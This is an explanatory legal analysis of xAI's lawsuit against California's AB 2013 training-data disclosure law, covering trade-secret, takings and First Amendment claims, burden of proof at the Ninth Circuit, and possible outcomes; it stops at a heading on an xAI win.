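xAI uses legal data to illustrate why the information is valuable. Many developers would think of taking court decisions from official court websites, but fewer might use Justia, which also publishes legal material, or assemble a collection of briefs on common legal questions. A rival that learned about such a source could get the same data. xAI also says that disclosing the size of its datasets would help competitors work out what they lack, and that disclosing its cleaning methods would reveal which data it thinks improves a model most.

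This argument can work even if the sources are public. xAI cites a 2006 decision by a federal court in California that a new combination of public information can be a trade secret. A developer could train entirely on public websites, and its choice of sites and how much of each it used could still be a valuable secret.

xAI also points out that judges have protected AI training data in copyright lawsuits, including one that authors brought against OpenAI. This is decent evidence that the data is commercially sensitive. But those protective orders covered the training data itself, which AB 2013 does not require anyone to publish.

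Whether disclosure would harm xAI depends on how much a summary would reveal. In its September reply brief to the Ninth Circuit, xAI argued that even a partial account of its sources could tip off rivals about what to collect for their own models, according to Popular AI. That is plausible for an unusual source, because a competitor may need only the idea of using it, but much less plausible for a source that all AI developers already use.

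LawAI thinks xAI probably has valuable secrets about its training data but doubts that a high-level summary would expose them. In its example, xAI could disclose that it filters data for quality without disclosing a new rule of thumb for choosing and filtering datasets.

### Has xAI identified a secret?

California argues that xAI has not named one specific trade secret it would have to publish. Judge Bernal reached a similar conclusion in March. According to PPC Land (2026), he accepted that information about datasets could in theory be a trade secret but found that xAI had mostly offered abstractions and hypotheticals. The Ninth Circuit requires a company to describe its secrets precisely enough to separate them from what people in the field generally know.

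In its complaint, xAI conceded that "many AI companies will have overlap in the datasets they use" but argued that the differences were what mattered. It did not allege there that it had any unique dataset, that its datasets were unusually large or small, or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. In its injunction motion, xAI said that its models will be better trained "so long as xAI uses datasets that its competitors do not", but it did not name any such dataset. The legal-data example is about what developers in general might do.

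xAI has an obvious difficulty here, because it cannot describe a secret in a public complaint without losing it. But courts deal with this problem all the time by letting companies file the sensitive details under seal. xAI could have told Bernal privately that it licensed a certain archive, that no major competitor was known to have it, and that AB 2013 would make xAI name it. The protective orders it cites show that judges are willing to keep such things confidential.

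Bernal therefore ruled on the evidence so far, finding that xAI was unlikely to win its property claim "based on the Complaint as pled" (quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026). xAI could provide specifics later. For now, the lack of them also weakens its speech claim, because a court can't easily call a burden undue when the company has not shown what it would lose.

### What xAI has published

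xAI (2025) put its California disclosure on the last pages of its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, a document mainly about catastrophic risks. The disclosure is dated 30 December 2025 and runs to fewer than 400 words. It follows the order of the law's twelve items.

The company has since published more in Europe, where the EU's AI Act also requires a public summary of training content. SpacexAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) covers Grok 4.5 and a fine-tuned version called Grok 4.6. The company updated it in August under its new name. The two documents describe different models and follow different forms, but they cover most of the same subjects.

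| AB 2013 item | California disclosure, December 2025 | EU summary, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sources or owners | Public internet data, third parties, users, contractors and data made in-house | The same groups, plus posts on X and "anonymized Cursor workflow data" |
| 2. Purpose | To build "maximally truth-seeking" models and speed up scientific discovery | For crawled web pages, to improve language understanding and reasoning |
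| 3. Size | Trillions to tens of trillions of tokens | Over 10 trillion text tokens, 1 billion images, and 1 million hours each of audio and video |
| 4. Types of data | Repeats the answer on sources and lists training methods | Text, images, audio and video, with examples such as scientific text and source code |
| 5. Intellectual property | Some public-domain data; xAI has the "necessary rights" to use the rest | Licenses from rightsholders; respects opt-outs |
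| 6. Bought or licensed | Some datasets | Licensed text and images, plus other private datasets |
| 7. Personal information | Datasets "may incidentally include" it | Uses people's interactions with Grok, subject to opt-outs; filters to reduce personal data |
| 8. Aggregate consumer information | Datasets "may incidentally include" it | No separate answer |
| 9. Cleaning | Yes, to help with the stages of training | Filters for quality, duplicates, safety, illegal content and personal data |
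| 10. Collection period | Since March 2023 and continuing | Web crawling from January 2024 to June 2026 |
| 11. First use | The month when each model began training | No separate answer |
| 12. Synthetic data | Yes, to improve the models | Yes, some of it from Grok 4.3, for areas where data is scarce |

xAI's claim that its California disclosure gives away no secrets is easy to believe. Several of the answers barely respond to the question. Under the types of data, the company does not mention text, images or sound. On intellectual property, it asserts that it has the rights it needs without stating whether the datasets contain copyrighted work. And "may incidentally include" is neither a yes nor a no.

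The EU summary is considerably more informative, which makes it harder for xAI to argue that disclosing anything beyond its December text would be ruinous. xAI has now disclosed roughly how much text, audio and video went into a recent model, so that information is no longer secret. But a range with no upper end doesn't reveal a dataset's actual size, and the summary doesn't give the proportions of the mixture. xAI also published its EU summaries months after Bernal ruled, and appeals courts normally work from the evidence the trial judge had.

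The December disclosure covers models up to Grok 4.1, so California's law requires xAI to publish another for Grok 4.5. The June version of the framework (xAI, 2026) no longer includes the California disclosure, although the company may have moved it to another page.

### How other developers answer

OpenAI's California summary describes its data in broad categories, much as xAI's does. According to *California Assembly Bill 2013 (2024)* on Kris Yotam's wiki, LawAI's commentators see OpenAI's and Anthropic's compliance as a weakness in xAI's case because it suggests that developers can satisfy the law without revealing anything sensitive. That argument is persuasive if California accepts general summaries, but otherwise OpenAI and Anthropic may have the same problem as xAI.

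The EU summaries are easier to compare because developers fill in a standard form. Maynard, in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, examined 11 entries in July 2026:

- **Sources.** OpenAI, Meta and xAI all reported using every type of source on the form: public datasets, licensed data, other private data, their own web crawlers, user data and synthetic data. Google answered only three of the six questions.
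- **Size.** Six entries reported more than 10 trillion text tokens, the top band. They included OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5, but also a small open model from Hugging Face with only three billion parameters. The other five were in the middle band, which runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion.
- **Licensing.** Bria, which makes image models, said it had trained Bria 3.2 only on commercially licensed images. It also gave by far the most exact size, up to 479 million images.

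A competitor can't learn much from the fact that xAI, OpenAI and Meta all ticked the same six boxes. Disclosure at this level of detail probably does xAI almost no harm. Bria disclosed more, but its licensing is a selling point, so its example doesn't prove that xAI could disclose as much without harm.

Stanford's 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index partly supports both sides. It found that developers are least open about data and computing power, which is consistent with xAI's claim that the information is valuable. But in a passage that Legal Advocates quotes, it also found this area the "most heterogeneous". Some developers therefore disclose far more than others and stay in business.

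### One answer written two ways

Suppose a fictional company called Larkspur sells a chatbot that answers legal questions. Item 1 requires it to give the "sources or owners" of its datasets, which it could do in broad terms or by naming its suppliers.

| | Broad answer | Named answer |
|---|---|---|
| What Larkspur writes | "Publicly available legal material, documents licensed from third parties, and text written by contractors." | "Opinions from federal and state court websites, appellate briefs licensed from Calder Brief Bank, and practice questions answered by lawyers at Finchley Data." |
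| What a customer learns | Larkspur paid for some of its data. She can't tell whether any of it is relevant to her dispute with her landlord. | The chatbot learned from court opinions, briefs and lawyers' answers. She can look up whether Calder's collection includes housing cases. |
| What a competitor learns | Very little, since most legal chatbots could give the same answer. | Which data Larkspur thought worth paying for, and whom to call to get it. |

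Larkspur could also give an answer between these two, writing that it used "court opinions, appellate briefs from a commercial archive, and practice questions answered by lawyers". The customer would learn nearly as much as from the named answer, and the competitor would still have to find the suppliers. xAI's argument about partial accounts applies to an answer like this, because it would give the idea of using briefs to a rival that had never thought of it. But most companies building a legal chatbot would think of briefs without help.

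The names can be useful to the public. A lawyer who sold her briefs to Calder, for example, would want to know where they had gone. Disclosing the names may do Larkspur little harm if it has an exclusive license, because a competitor couldn't simply buy the same collection. Without an exclusive license, the competitor could have it within weeks.

xAI's own EU summaries contain a small example of the same choice. In July, xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) listed "social media posts" among its sources. The August version specifies X, and for Grok 4.6 it names Cursor, an AI coding tool. A programmer who uses Cursor would want to know that. A competitor learns that xAI sees value in records of how programmers work. xAI was evidently willing to name this source, which shows that names are not always too sensitive to publish, though it may guard others more closely.

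xAI has not named the websites it relies on most. The EU form requires developers to list the sites that supplied the most data, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. In July, xAI wrote that these sites included research repositories, patent databases and government resources, but it named none of them. In August, it removed patent databases from that answer and added X as an example of a content-sharing service.

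AB 2013 does not settle which of Larkspur's answers is enough. The word "owners" suggests names, because an owner is normally a particular person or company. But the law lets a developer give sources *or* owners, and a "high-level summary" can reasonably describe sources by category. Goodwin (2026), another law firm, reports that xAI's complaint objects to revealing sources "beyond the Internet writ large". xAI had already done so in December by mentioning third parties, users and contractors, so the remaining dispute is how much more specific it must be.

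xAI's burden is small if the law requires only a broad description of the data, but it could be large if xAI must name its suppliers. California would then have to explain why consumers need the names and not just a description. The middle reading looks like the best fit for a law about consumer choice, because it helps customers far more than a broad description does and burdens the developer much less than naming suppliers would.

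### The property claim and *Monsanto*

xAI's Takings Clause claim depends on the same secrets. It relies heavily on *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), in which the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Constitution. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data to get permission to sell its pesticides. Congress let the agency disclose some of that data and use it when considering competitors' applications. The Court said that the right to exclude others is central to a trade secret, and that an owner who has to disclose the secret loses the property.

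xAI makes less of the rest of the decision. The Court asked what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it handed over each set of data. Between 1972 and 1978, federal law had promised to keep trade secrets confidential, so disclosing data from those years could be a taking. After 1978 the law warned companies that the agency might disclose their data. Monsanto had submitted data anyway in return for permission to sell its products, and it had no claim for that period.

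xAI answers that it started work in early 2023, before anyone had introduced AB 2013, and expected ordinary trade-secret law to protect it. That is reasonable for Grok-1. It is less convincing for Grok 4.1, which by xAI's own account began training around May 2025, eight months after the governor signed the bill. So xAI's claim is strongest for its oldest models, whose data is probably the least valuable to a competitor today.

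xAI has a better reply in a later Supreme Court case, *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), which its motion did not cite. The government argued in *Horne* that by choosing to sell raisins, growers had accepted a rule requiring them to give up part of their crop. The Court rejected the comparison with *Monsanto*. It said that permission to sell dangerous pesticides was a valuable government benefit, while selling raisins was not a special benefit that the government could withhold until growers gave up their property. Offering a chatbot seems closer to selling raisins, because nobody needs a license from California to do it.

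xAI also cites *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), which is awkward for anyone who compares AB 2013 to an ingredient label. Massachusetts had required cigarette makers to list the added ingredients in each brand, in order of amount, and allowed the state to publish the lists. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, held that this was an unconstitutional taking, although the judges in the majority did not agree on a single rationale. The lead opinion said that a state should have to show "more than a possible beneficial effect" before it destroys valuable secrets. But a ranked list of ingredients for every brand is much closer to a recipe than "publicly available Internet data" is.

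If xAI proves in its property claim that California would destroy a valuable secret for little public benefit, the same evidence could support its speech claim by suggesting that the disclosure is unduly burdensome or broader than necessary. But the remedies for the two claims differ, because the Court said in *Monsanto* that judges should not block a taking for public use when the owner can sue for compensation afterwards. xAI says California has provided no way for it to get compensation. A win on the speech claim would let xAI keep its secrets without resolving that dispute.

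### Does uncertainty add to the burden?

xAI's vagueness claim is partly about the same choice between broad and named answers. The company argues that developers who don't know how much to write will disclose more than the law requires, to be safe. It also suggests that they may drop datasets that California might consider biased. The second argument is the more relevant to the First Amendment, since changing the training data could change what a chatbot tells people. But xAI's motion does not identify any dataset that it has dropped or plans to drop.

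Bernal was not persuaded that the terms were too vague. He noted that xAI used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without apparent difficulty, and that a list of requirements can give fair warning without being exhaustive. These are fair answers about the vocabulary, but Larkspur still can't tell from them whether it has to name Calder Brief Bank.

The uncertainty is also a problem for xAI, which argues both that AB 2013 will destroy its trade secrets and that nobody can tell what the law requires. Both claims could be true if the state enforced the law aggressively, but a court can't tell whether xAI will lose anything without knowing whether the company must name its suppliers.

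California has not publicly called xAI's summary, or any other developer's, inadequate, and in late November 2026 Popular AI still described enforcement as a possibility. But the state declined to rule out enforcement against xAI, and Bernal held that this, together with xAI's limited disclosure, created a credible enough threat for the lawsuit to go ahead. After the February hearing, he ordered the state to file more information. According to Law360's *X.AI LLC v. Rob Bonta*, xAI complained that the response still did not properly address whether California planned any enforcement action. California's lawyers now tell the Ninth Circuit that AB 2013 requires only high-level descriptions, the reading that would harm xAI least.

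## What did the judges ask, and who must prove whether the demand is reasonable?

Neither side has much evidence on the disputed facts. California's allies cite no study in which people used a training-data summary to choose a different model, and xAI has not named any trade secret that it would have to reveal. With so little evidence, the result can depend on which side has the burden of proof, because that side loses if the court can't tell who is right. At the November hearing, two of the judges' questions pointed to different answers about which side has that burden.

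### The hearing in Pasadena

Judges Johnnie Rawlinson and Danielle Forrest and a third judge, surnamed Smith, heard 46 minutes of argument in the appeal in Pasadena on 18 November 2026.

Rawlinson asked whether it is reasonable for citizens to know what goes into AI models. Most people would say yes. The question also suggests that the burden of proof is on xAI, so California may ask for the information unless xAI can show that the request is unreasonable.

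Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, according to Popular AI, which cites a Reuters report. Her question assumes that the state has to justify its demands. It also relates to xAI's objection that no disclosure law would ever fail if informing consumers were reason enough.

Her question can be about which facts the Constitution would never let a state make a company publish, or about how much California can demand under AB 2013, whose twelve items follow the words "including, but not limited to". A lawyer for the state can answer the second question by promising that general descriptions are enough, but the promise has limited legal value. In *Virginia v. American Booksellers Association* (1988), the Supreme Court declined to treat a state attorney general's reading of a statute as authoritative because it did not bind the state's courts or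 local prosecutors. That matters here because district attorneys can also sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, the likely means of enforcing AB 2013.

The third judge, identified only as Smith, could be Milan Smith or N. Randy Smith, who have both served on the Ninth Circuit in recent years. Which of them sat could be important, because Milan Smith wrote *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the decision on social media reports that helps xAI most. Even if he was on the panel, he might not vote for xAI, since he would also have to follow *Stolfi* and may think that a list of data sources has little in common with a platform's opinions about hate speech.

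The judges' political backgrounds don't help much in predicting the outcome. Bill Clinton appointed Rawlinson, George W. Bush appointed both Smiths, and Donald Trump appointed Forrest. But in *X Corp.*, judges chosen by Bush, Trump and Joe Biden agreed that the reports California required from social media companies were probably unconstitutional.

Questions at argument are not rulings, and judges often put the hardest question to the side they expect to support. Forrest may have wanted California to supply a limit that she could write into an opinion in its favor. Rawlinson may have wanted to hear xAI's best reply to an obvious point. A 2010 study of the Supreme Court by Lee Epstein, William Landes and Richard Posner found that the side facing more questions was more likely to lose, but we can't infer much from a pattern across many cases about what one judge meant by one question.

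### Why plaintiffs normally have the burden

Because xAI is asking for an injunction, it may seem that xAI must show the demand is unreasonable. The leading case on injunctions, *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), concerned the Navy's use of sonar in training exercises off southern California. Environmental groups said the sonar injured whales and other marine mammals, and a trial judge restricted the exercises while their lawsuit continued.

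The Ninth Circuit had said that a plaintiff with a strong case could get a preliminary injunction by showing a "possibility" of irreparable harm. The Supreme Court found this too lenient and required plaintiffs to show that irreparable harm is likely, as they must for success on the merits. It called a preliminary injunction "an extraordinary remedy never awarded as of right".

Judges are cautious about blocking a law before trial because they usually have only written statements and a short hearing to go on, and a mistake may leave a valid law unenforced for years. When Judge Bernal refused to block AB 2013, he decided only that xAI had not met the demanding standard for emergency relief. Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that he "was not blessing the law's constitutionality."

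Press accounts of Bernal's order describe the burden as xAI's. Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026) reports that, in his view, the company "had not yet shown it was likely to prove" a violation of its free-speech rights. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism that xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" made it difficult to find that the company had met "the heavy burden" of showing it was likely to succeed.

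All of this is consistent with *Winter*. But *Winter* concerned an environmental law, and the Court did not discuss what "likely to succeed" means when the government would have to justify its conduct at trial. The Court had already addressed that question in two earlier cases.

### When the government has to justify itself

*Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2004) concerned the Child Online Protection Act, which made it a crime for commercial websites to post material "harmful to minors" where children could see it. Website operators and free-speech groups asked for a preliminary injunction. They argued that parents could protect children with filtering software, which would leave adults free to read what they liked.

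Because the act restricted speech based on its content, the government would have had to prove at trial that filters were less effective than criminal penalties. The Supreme Court held that the government had the same burden at the injunction stage, so the challengers were likely to win unless the government met it. On the evidence so far, the government had not, and the Court left the injunction in place by five votes to four.

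*Gonzales v. O Centro Espírita Beneficente União do Vegetal* (2006) is even more useful for xAI because the trial judge had found the evidence evenly balanced. O Centro is a small religious group, originally from Brazil, whose members drink a tea containing a hallucinogen that federal law bans. It sought an injunction under the Religious Freedom Restoration Act, which makes the government justify any substantial burden on religious practice. The government said that the tea endangered members' health and might reach recreational drug users. The judge found that neither side had stronger evidence on these two points and granted the injunction.

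The government argued that if the evidence was evenly balanced, the party asking for an injunction should lose. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that "the burdens at the preliminary injunction stage track the burdens at trial." Since the government would have to justify the ban at trial, it also had to justify it at this earlier stage, and it would lose if the evidence was evenly balanced.

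The Ninth Circuit has turned this into a two-step rule. In *Thalheimer v. City of San Diego* (2011), a campaign-contribution case decided after *Winter*, it said that a plaintiff must first make a "colorable claim" that a law infringes or threatens its First Amendment rights. The claim must be plausible, which is a much lower standard than proof. The burden then shifts to the government to justify the law.

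This is consistent with *Winter*. The plaintiff must still show that it will probably win, but it can do so by pointing out that the government has not supplied the justification it will need. xAI should meet the first step easily, because AB 2013 makes it write and publish a statement about its product on its own website, and the Supreme Court has long treated compelled statements of fact as a First Amendment matter.

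The two-step rule also applies outside strict scrutiny. In *Doe v. Harris* (2014), the Ninth Circuit considered a California law that made registered sex offenders give the police their email addresses and online usernames. The court applied intermediate scrutiny, but still expected the state to justify the law at the injunction stage, and upheld the order blocking the requirement. An important difference from xAI's case is that the law threatened people's ability to speak anonymously, including about politics. But the decision shows that neither a more lenient test nor a disclosure requirement by itself relieves the state of the burden of justifying the law.

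### The burden in disclosure cases

*NIFLA* answers the question more directly, because the Supreme Court was reviewing a refusal to block a disclosure law, as the Ninth Circuit is now. The notice about abortions applied to licensed pregnancy centers. The law also required unlicensed centers to state, in a posted notice and in their advertising, that California had not licensed them as medical facilities.

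The notice for unlicensed centers was true and did not directly concern abortion. The justices did not decide whether *Zauderer*, the most lenient test, applied to it, because they concluded that the notice would fail even that test. Under *Zauderer*, a disclosure can't be "unjustified or unduly burdensome", and California had "the burden to prove" that the notice was neither.

California did not meet that burden. It said it wanted women to know when they were getting care from licensed professionals, but it pointed to nothing suggesting that they didn't already know. The 29-word notice was also awkward to use. Centers in some counties had to reproduce it in as many as 13 languages, and the Court observed that even a two-word billboard reading "Choose Life" would have to include the whole notice. These facts were clear from the law itself, so the centers needed little evidence of their own.

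The Ninth Circuit applied *NIFLA* the next year in *American Beverage Association*, the case about warnings on advertisements for sugary drinks. San Francisco had to show that its warning was neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome. The city's expert had worked on a study of warnings half as large, which made it hard to defend requiring a warning that filled a fifth of every advertisement. This was also an appeal from the denial of a preliminary injunction, and the beverage companies won.

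The government also has the burden of proof under *Central Hudson*, though it is easier to meet than under strict scrutiny. In *Board of Trustees v. Fox*, the Supreme Court required only a reasonable fit but said that the state "must affirmatively establish" it. So even if the Constitution requires only that AB 2013 be reasonable, California has to show that it is.

*X Corp.* is consistent with this allocation. In a passage that The Volokh Conspiracy excerpts, Milan Smith wrote that California could not make platforms reveal their views on contested posts "without satisfying strict scrutiny", which means the state must satisfy the test.

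The Supreme Court has also made California justify a disclosure that the public would not have seen. The rule in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021) required charities to give the attorney general the names of their major donors. The state said that the information helped it detect fraud. Trial evidence showed that investigators had hardly ever relied on the lists when opening a case, and the Court struck the rule down. The claim to privacy is stronger for donors' names than for datasets, because people may stop supporting a cause if they fear exposure, and the Court used a stricter test than either of the commercial-speech tests. But the decision shows that a state takes a risk when it defends a disclosure rule by describing how the information might be useful.

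### How much California has to prove

A party with the burden of proof doesn't always have to produce a study, since the judges in both *Zauderer* and *Stolfi* accepted common sense. Rawlinson's question could therefore help California. If it is obvious that people can reasonably want to know what goes into an AI model, the state may have met part of its burden before it offers any evidence.

Common sense easily supports the claim that a patient might want to know whether a medical chatbot learned from medical texts. It gives some support to the claim that an outside reviewer could use a summary to look for problems. It does little to explain why a developer must write a summary for a model that nobody can use any more, or why describing a supplier would be too vague and the developer would have to name it.

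The unclear wording of AB 2013 therefore makes xAI's property claim harder for xAI to prove and its speech claim harder for California to defend against. To win the property claim, xAI has to prove that California is taking a trade secret, which is difficult while nobody knows how much detail the state will demand. The same uncertainty makes it difficult for California to establish, as *Central Hudson* requires on the speech claim, that the law reaches no further than reasonably necessary. The state's lawyers have a strong incentive to tell the judges that the law requires very little, since that reading is the easiest to justify.

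### Did Judge Bernal put the burden on the wrong side?

Bernal's sentence about a "heavy burden" probably doesn't hurt California's case. His complaint about generalizations and hypotheticals resembles what he wrote about xAI's trade secrets, so he may well have been discussing the property claim, on which xAI does have the burden of proof.

His analysis of the speech claim is easier to challenge. He thought it possible but not likely that xAI would win under *Central Hudson*, and he left the usefulness of the summaries, the law's breadth and part of California's interest to later evidence.

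Under *O Centro*, this kind of uncertainty should usually help the plaintiff. If California has to justify AB 2013, a judge who can't yet tell whether the law is justified should not deny the injunction on the ground that a justification may appear later. xAI's opening brief similarly accused Bernal of relying on "speculation". The company does not need to prove that consumers would ignore the summaries, and it can say that the state passed up its chance to show otherwise.

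The ruling is defensible. Bernal said it "strains credulity" to think the summaries useless to every consumer, which reads like a finding, on common sense alone, that the law does some good. If the panel agrees and thinks California has a substantial interest under *Stolfi*, the state may have met most of its burden without new evidence. Bernal's remarks about future evidence would then mean only that xAI could still rebut the state's case at trial.

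This defense supports the usefulness of the summaries better than it supports the law's breadth. *Fox* requires the state to establish a reasonable fit, and Bernal's remark about consumers does not explain why covering every model since 2022 is reasonable. A panel that held the state to its burden would have to find that explanation in the legislative record or in California's brief. It could do so itself, because an appeals court decides independently whether a trial judge used the right legal rule, although it defers more to the judge's findings of fact and overall decision on an injunction.

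The choice of test does not fix the problem with Bernal's approach to the burden. *Zauderer* allows a looser fit, but *NIFLA* still requires the state to show that the disclosure is justified and not unduly burdensome. The Knight Institute argues that under a relaxed standard xAI "has not shown" that AB 2013 violates the First Amendment. That is hard to reconcile with *NIFLA* if it means xAI has the burden of proof on whether the law is justified. It makes more sense as a statement about the appeal as a whole, since xAI lost in the trial court and has to give the Ninth Circuit a reason to reverse.

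### Facial challenges and *Moody*

The rule changes when a plaintiff attacks a law in all its applications. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), technology trade associations asked courts to block Florida's and Texas's social media laws entirely. The lower courts had mostly discussed the laws' effects on the main feeds of large platforms such as Facebook and YouTube. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because nobody had worked out whether the laws also covered services such as direct messages, online marketplaces or payments, where the First Amendment analysis could be quite different.

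The Court described two steps for a facial challenge under the First Amendment:

- work out the law's full scope, meaning which companies and activities it covers;
- decide which applications are unconstitutional and compare them with the rest.

The law is invalid on its face only if its unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. The plaintiff must show this, even when seeking a preliminary injunction. The Court said that the associations' decision to bring facial challenges "comes at a cost".

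Under *Moody*, the plaintiff has something more to prove first, but the government must still justify a particular application. The Ninth Circuit applied *Moody* in *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a case about California's law on children's use of online services. It kept the block on the requirement that businesses report how their products might harm children. Every covered business would have to give an opinion on that subject, so the constitutional problem was the same each time and the court did not need a long inquiry into different applications. But it lifted the block on several other parts of the law because the trial judge had not examined their full scope.

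A facial challenge to AB 2013 would be hard to win under these rules. The law covers OpenAI, a state university that releases a chatbot, and a hobbyist who fine-tunes an open model and offers it to the public. Some developers have secrets to protect, while others, such as Bria, advertise where their data comes from. A hobbyist who used one public dataset could write the summary in an afternoon. xAI would have to show that the law is unconstitutional for so many developers that the court should strike it down despite these easy cases.

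xAI avoided most of this difficulty by bringing its speech claim only as applied to itself. It does not have to prove anything about hobbyists or Bria, and *Moody* gives California no direct way to shift the burden on that claim. *Moody* would matter for the vagueness claim if the panel accepted that xAI had brought it facially as well, but Bernal treated it as an as-applied claim.

However, a plaintiff can't avoid the facial standard just by calling a challenge "as-applied". In *John Doe No. 1 v. Reed* (2010), people who had signed a Washington State referendum petition tried to keep their names from the public. They described part of their case as an as-applied challenge, but it covered every referendum petition. "The label is not what matters," the Court said, and plaintiffs must meet the standard for a facial challenge to the extent that their claim and the relief they want reach beyond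 their own circumstances.

The words "Action seeking statewide relief" on the first page of xAI's injunction motion do not make the challenge facial, because an order protecting one company could still apply throughout California. The breadth of xAI's arguments is a better reason for caution. xAI argues that training-data summaries are not commercial speech and that consumer curiosity can't justify disclosure, and both arguments would apply to nearly every developer. The panel can consider them without assessing the whole law if xAI asks only for its own protection, but xAI will have to deal with *Moody* if it wants an order that protects other developers too.

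An as-applied claim also has a drawback for xAI, because the court has to look at xAI's own circumstances, and xAI has said little about them. A trade association could argue about developers in general, but xAI's references to what "many AI companies" do are less useful for showing how AB 2013 affects xAI.

### When the burden would be xAI's

In several situations, xAI would have to show that California's demand is unreasonable, or something close to it. The most favorable to the state is rational-basis review, the test courts apply to ordinary economic laws, such as most rules about business licenses or package sizes. The court presumes the law is valid, and the challenger has to rule out every justification anyone could plausibly imagine. The state doesn't need evidence.

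Some judges have come close to using that test for compelled disclosures. In *New York State Restaurant Association v. New York City Board of Health* (2009), the Second Circuit upheld a rule that chain restaurants post calorie counts on their menus. It cited *Zauderer* and described the test for factual commercial disclosures as rational-basis review. On that view, the answer to Rawlinson's question would nearly decide the case, and a restaurant or an AI company would have to explain why nobody could reasonably want the information.

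The calorie decision is difficult to read so broadly now, because the Supreme Court decided *NIFLA* nine years later. The state may still need only a reasonable connection between the disclosure and its goal. But it must prove that the disclosure is justified and not unduly burdensome, so it can't leave the company to disprove every possible reason for the law. The calorie decision also comes from another circuit, whereas *American Beverage* binds the panel that heard xAI's appeal.

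xAI does have the burden on its other two constitutional claims. It has to establish that AB 2013 would take a trade secret it owns, or that the law is too vague. The general statement that xAI must prove its case is therefore correct for two of its three claims. Even on these claims, though, the question is not whether California's request is reasonable.

The burden is therefore different for different parts of the case:

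| Question | Who has to persuade the court? |
|---|---|
| Does AB 2013 plausibly infringe xAI's freedom of speech? | xAI |
| Are the summaries commercial speech, and which test applies? | Mainly a legal question, which the judges decide for themselves |
| Does the law meet the *Central Hudson* test? | California |
| Is the disclosure justified, and not unduly burdensome, under *Zauderer*? | California |
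| Would the law take a trade secret, or is it too vague? | xAI |
| Is the law invalid for developers in general? | xAI, if it brings a facial claim |
| Would xAI suffer irreparable harm without an injunction? | xAI, though a likely First Amendment violation largely settles the point |

Lawyers distinguish the burden of persuasion, which decides who loses if the evidence is evenly balanced, from the burden of production, which is the duty to offer some evidence on a point. California faces a practical limit on the evidence it can produce. San Francisco could study how large its warning needed to be, but California can't investigate the commercial value of a dataset that only xAI knows exists.

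A court can therefore make California justify AB 2013 and still expect xAI to say what it would lose by complying. Until xAI identifies a specific loss, the state can argue that the general summaries other developers have already posted place little burden on anyone. Rawlinson's apparent starting point is persuasive on this narrower question, because only xAI can show why the demand is unreasonable in its own case.

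## What could the court decide, and what would each ruling change?

The panel can uphold or overturn Judge Bernal's refusal to block AB 2013, or send the question back to him. It could reach any of these results for more than one reason, and its reasoning will affect other developers and other states' laws more than the result will.

| Ruling | AB 2013 | xAI | The paused case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uphold under *Zauderer* | Stays in force | Must keep publishing, and needs proof of an undue burden to revive its speech claim | Resumes, mainly on trade secrets and vagueness |
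| Uphold under *Central Hudson* | Stays in force | Must keep publishing, but can still argue that the law reaches too far | Resumes, with more evidence from both sides |
| Uphold because xAI's record is thin | Stays in force, with the legal test unsettled | Can return with specific secrets and costs | Resumes roughly where it stopped |
| Send back for the right test | Stays in force unless a judge orders otherwise | Gets a second chance at an injunction | Resumes with a new injunction ruling |
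| Reverse under *Central Hudson* | California can't enforce some or all of it against xAI for now | Gets temporary protection | Resumes, and California can try to justify the law at trial |
| Reverse under strict scrutiny | California can't enforce it against xAI for now | Gets temporary protection and a precedent that nearly wins its speech claim | Resumes, but the state may prefer to settle |

### If California wins

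To uphold the order under *Zauderer*, the judges would have to extend the Ninth Circuit's ruling on cell phone notices in shops to disclosures on a developer's website. Transformer reports that California and its allies want this outcome because it would protect existing disclosure laws and leave legislators free to write more. After such a ruling, xAI could go back to Bernal with evidence that the summaries chill its speech, but it would no longer be enough to show that model cards inform people better.

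A ruling under *Central Hudson* could take two forms. The panel could hold that California has already satisfied the test, as the Ninth Circuit held for Oregon in *Stolfi*, or it could agree with Bernal that xAI could win but has not shown that it probably will. The panel may prefer the second form because xAI's case is at its beginning. *Stolfi* was more than five years old when the Ninth Circuit ruled, and the trial judge had already given the drug manufacturers summary judgment, a final ruling without a trial.

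The second form would give other companies a reason to sue. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer at Legal Advocates, told Transformer that repeated requests for injunctions could leave AI laws "pausing or possibly unpausing unpredictably" while the models improve quickly.

The judges could also uphold the order on the narrow ground that xAI has offered so few specifics. That reasoning works well for the property and vagueness claims but less well for the speech claim, on which California has the burden of proof. For that claim, the panel would also need to find that the general summaries already online satisfy AB 2013 and that California has justified requiring at least that much.

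California's lawyers have invited such a ruling by saying that the law requires only high-level descriptions. If they win on that basis, judicial estoppel could hold the state to that position. Under this doctrine, which the Supreme Court explained in *New Hampshire v. Maine* (2001), a party that wins by taking one position generally can't take the opposite position later. The attorney general would then struggle to demand the names of xAI's suppliers, although a district attorney might still try. xAI could therefore get much of the protection it wants even if it loses the appeal.

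The Ninth Circuit could also ask the California Supreme Court how much detail the law requires. The federal appeals court in New York did this in *Volokh v. James* (2025), when it asked the state's highest court questions about a New York law on hateful posts on social media. An answer would take months, and xAI would have to comply in the meantime.

### If the panel sends the case back

The panel might decide that Bernal used the wrong test, or that he held California's missing evidence against xAI. It could then cancel his order without granting an injunction and tell him to decide again.

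Bernal would probably want facts that neither side has supplied. California could submit statements from hospitals, reviewers or others who use the summaries. xAI could identify a trade secret under seal. Other states would learn from the ruling how to defend a disclosure law, but not whether their own is valid.

### If xAI wins

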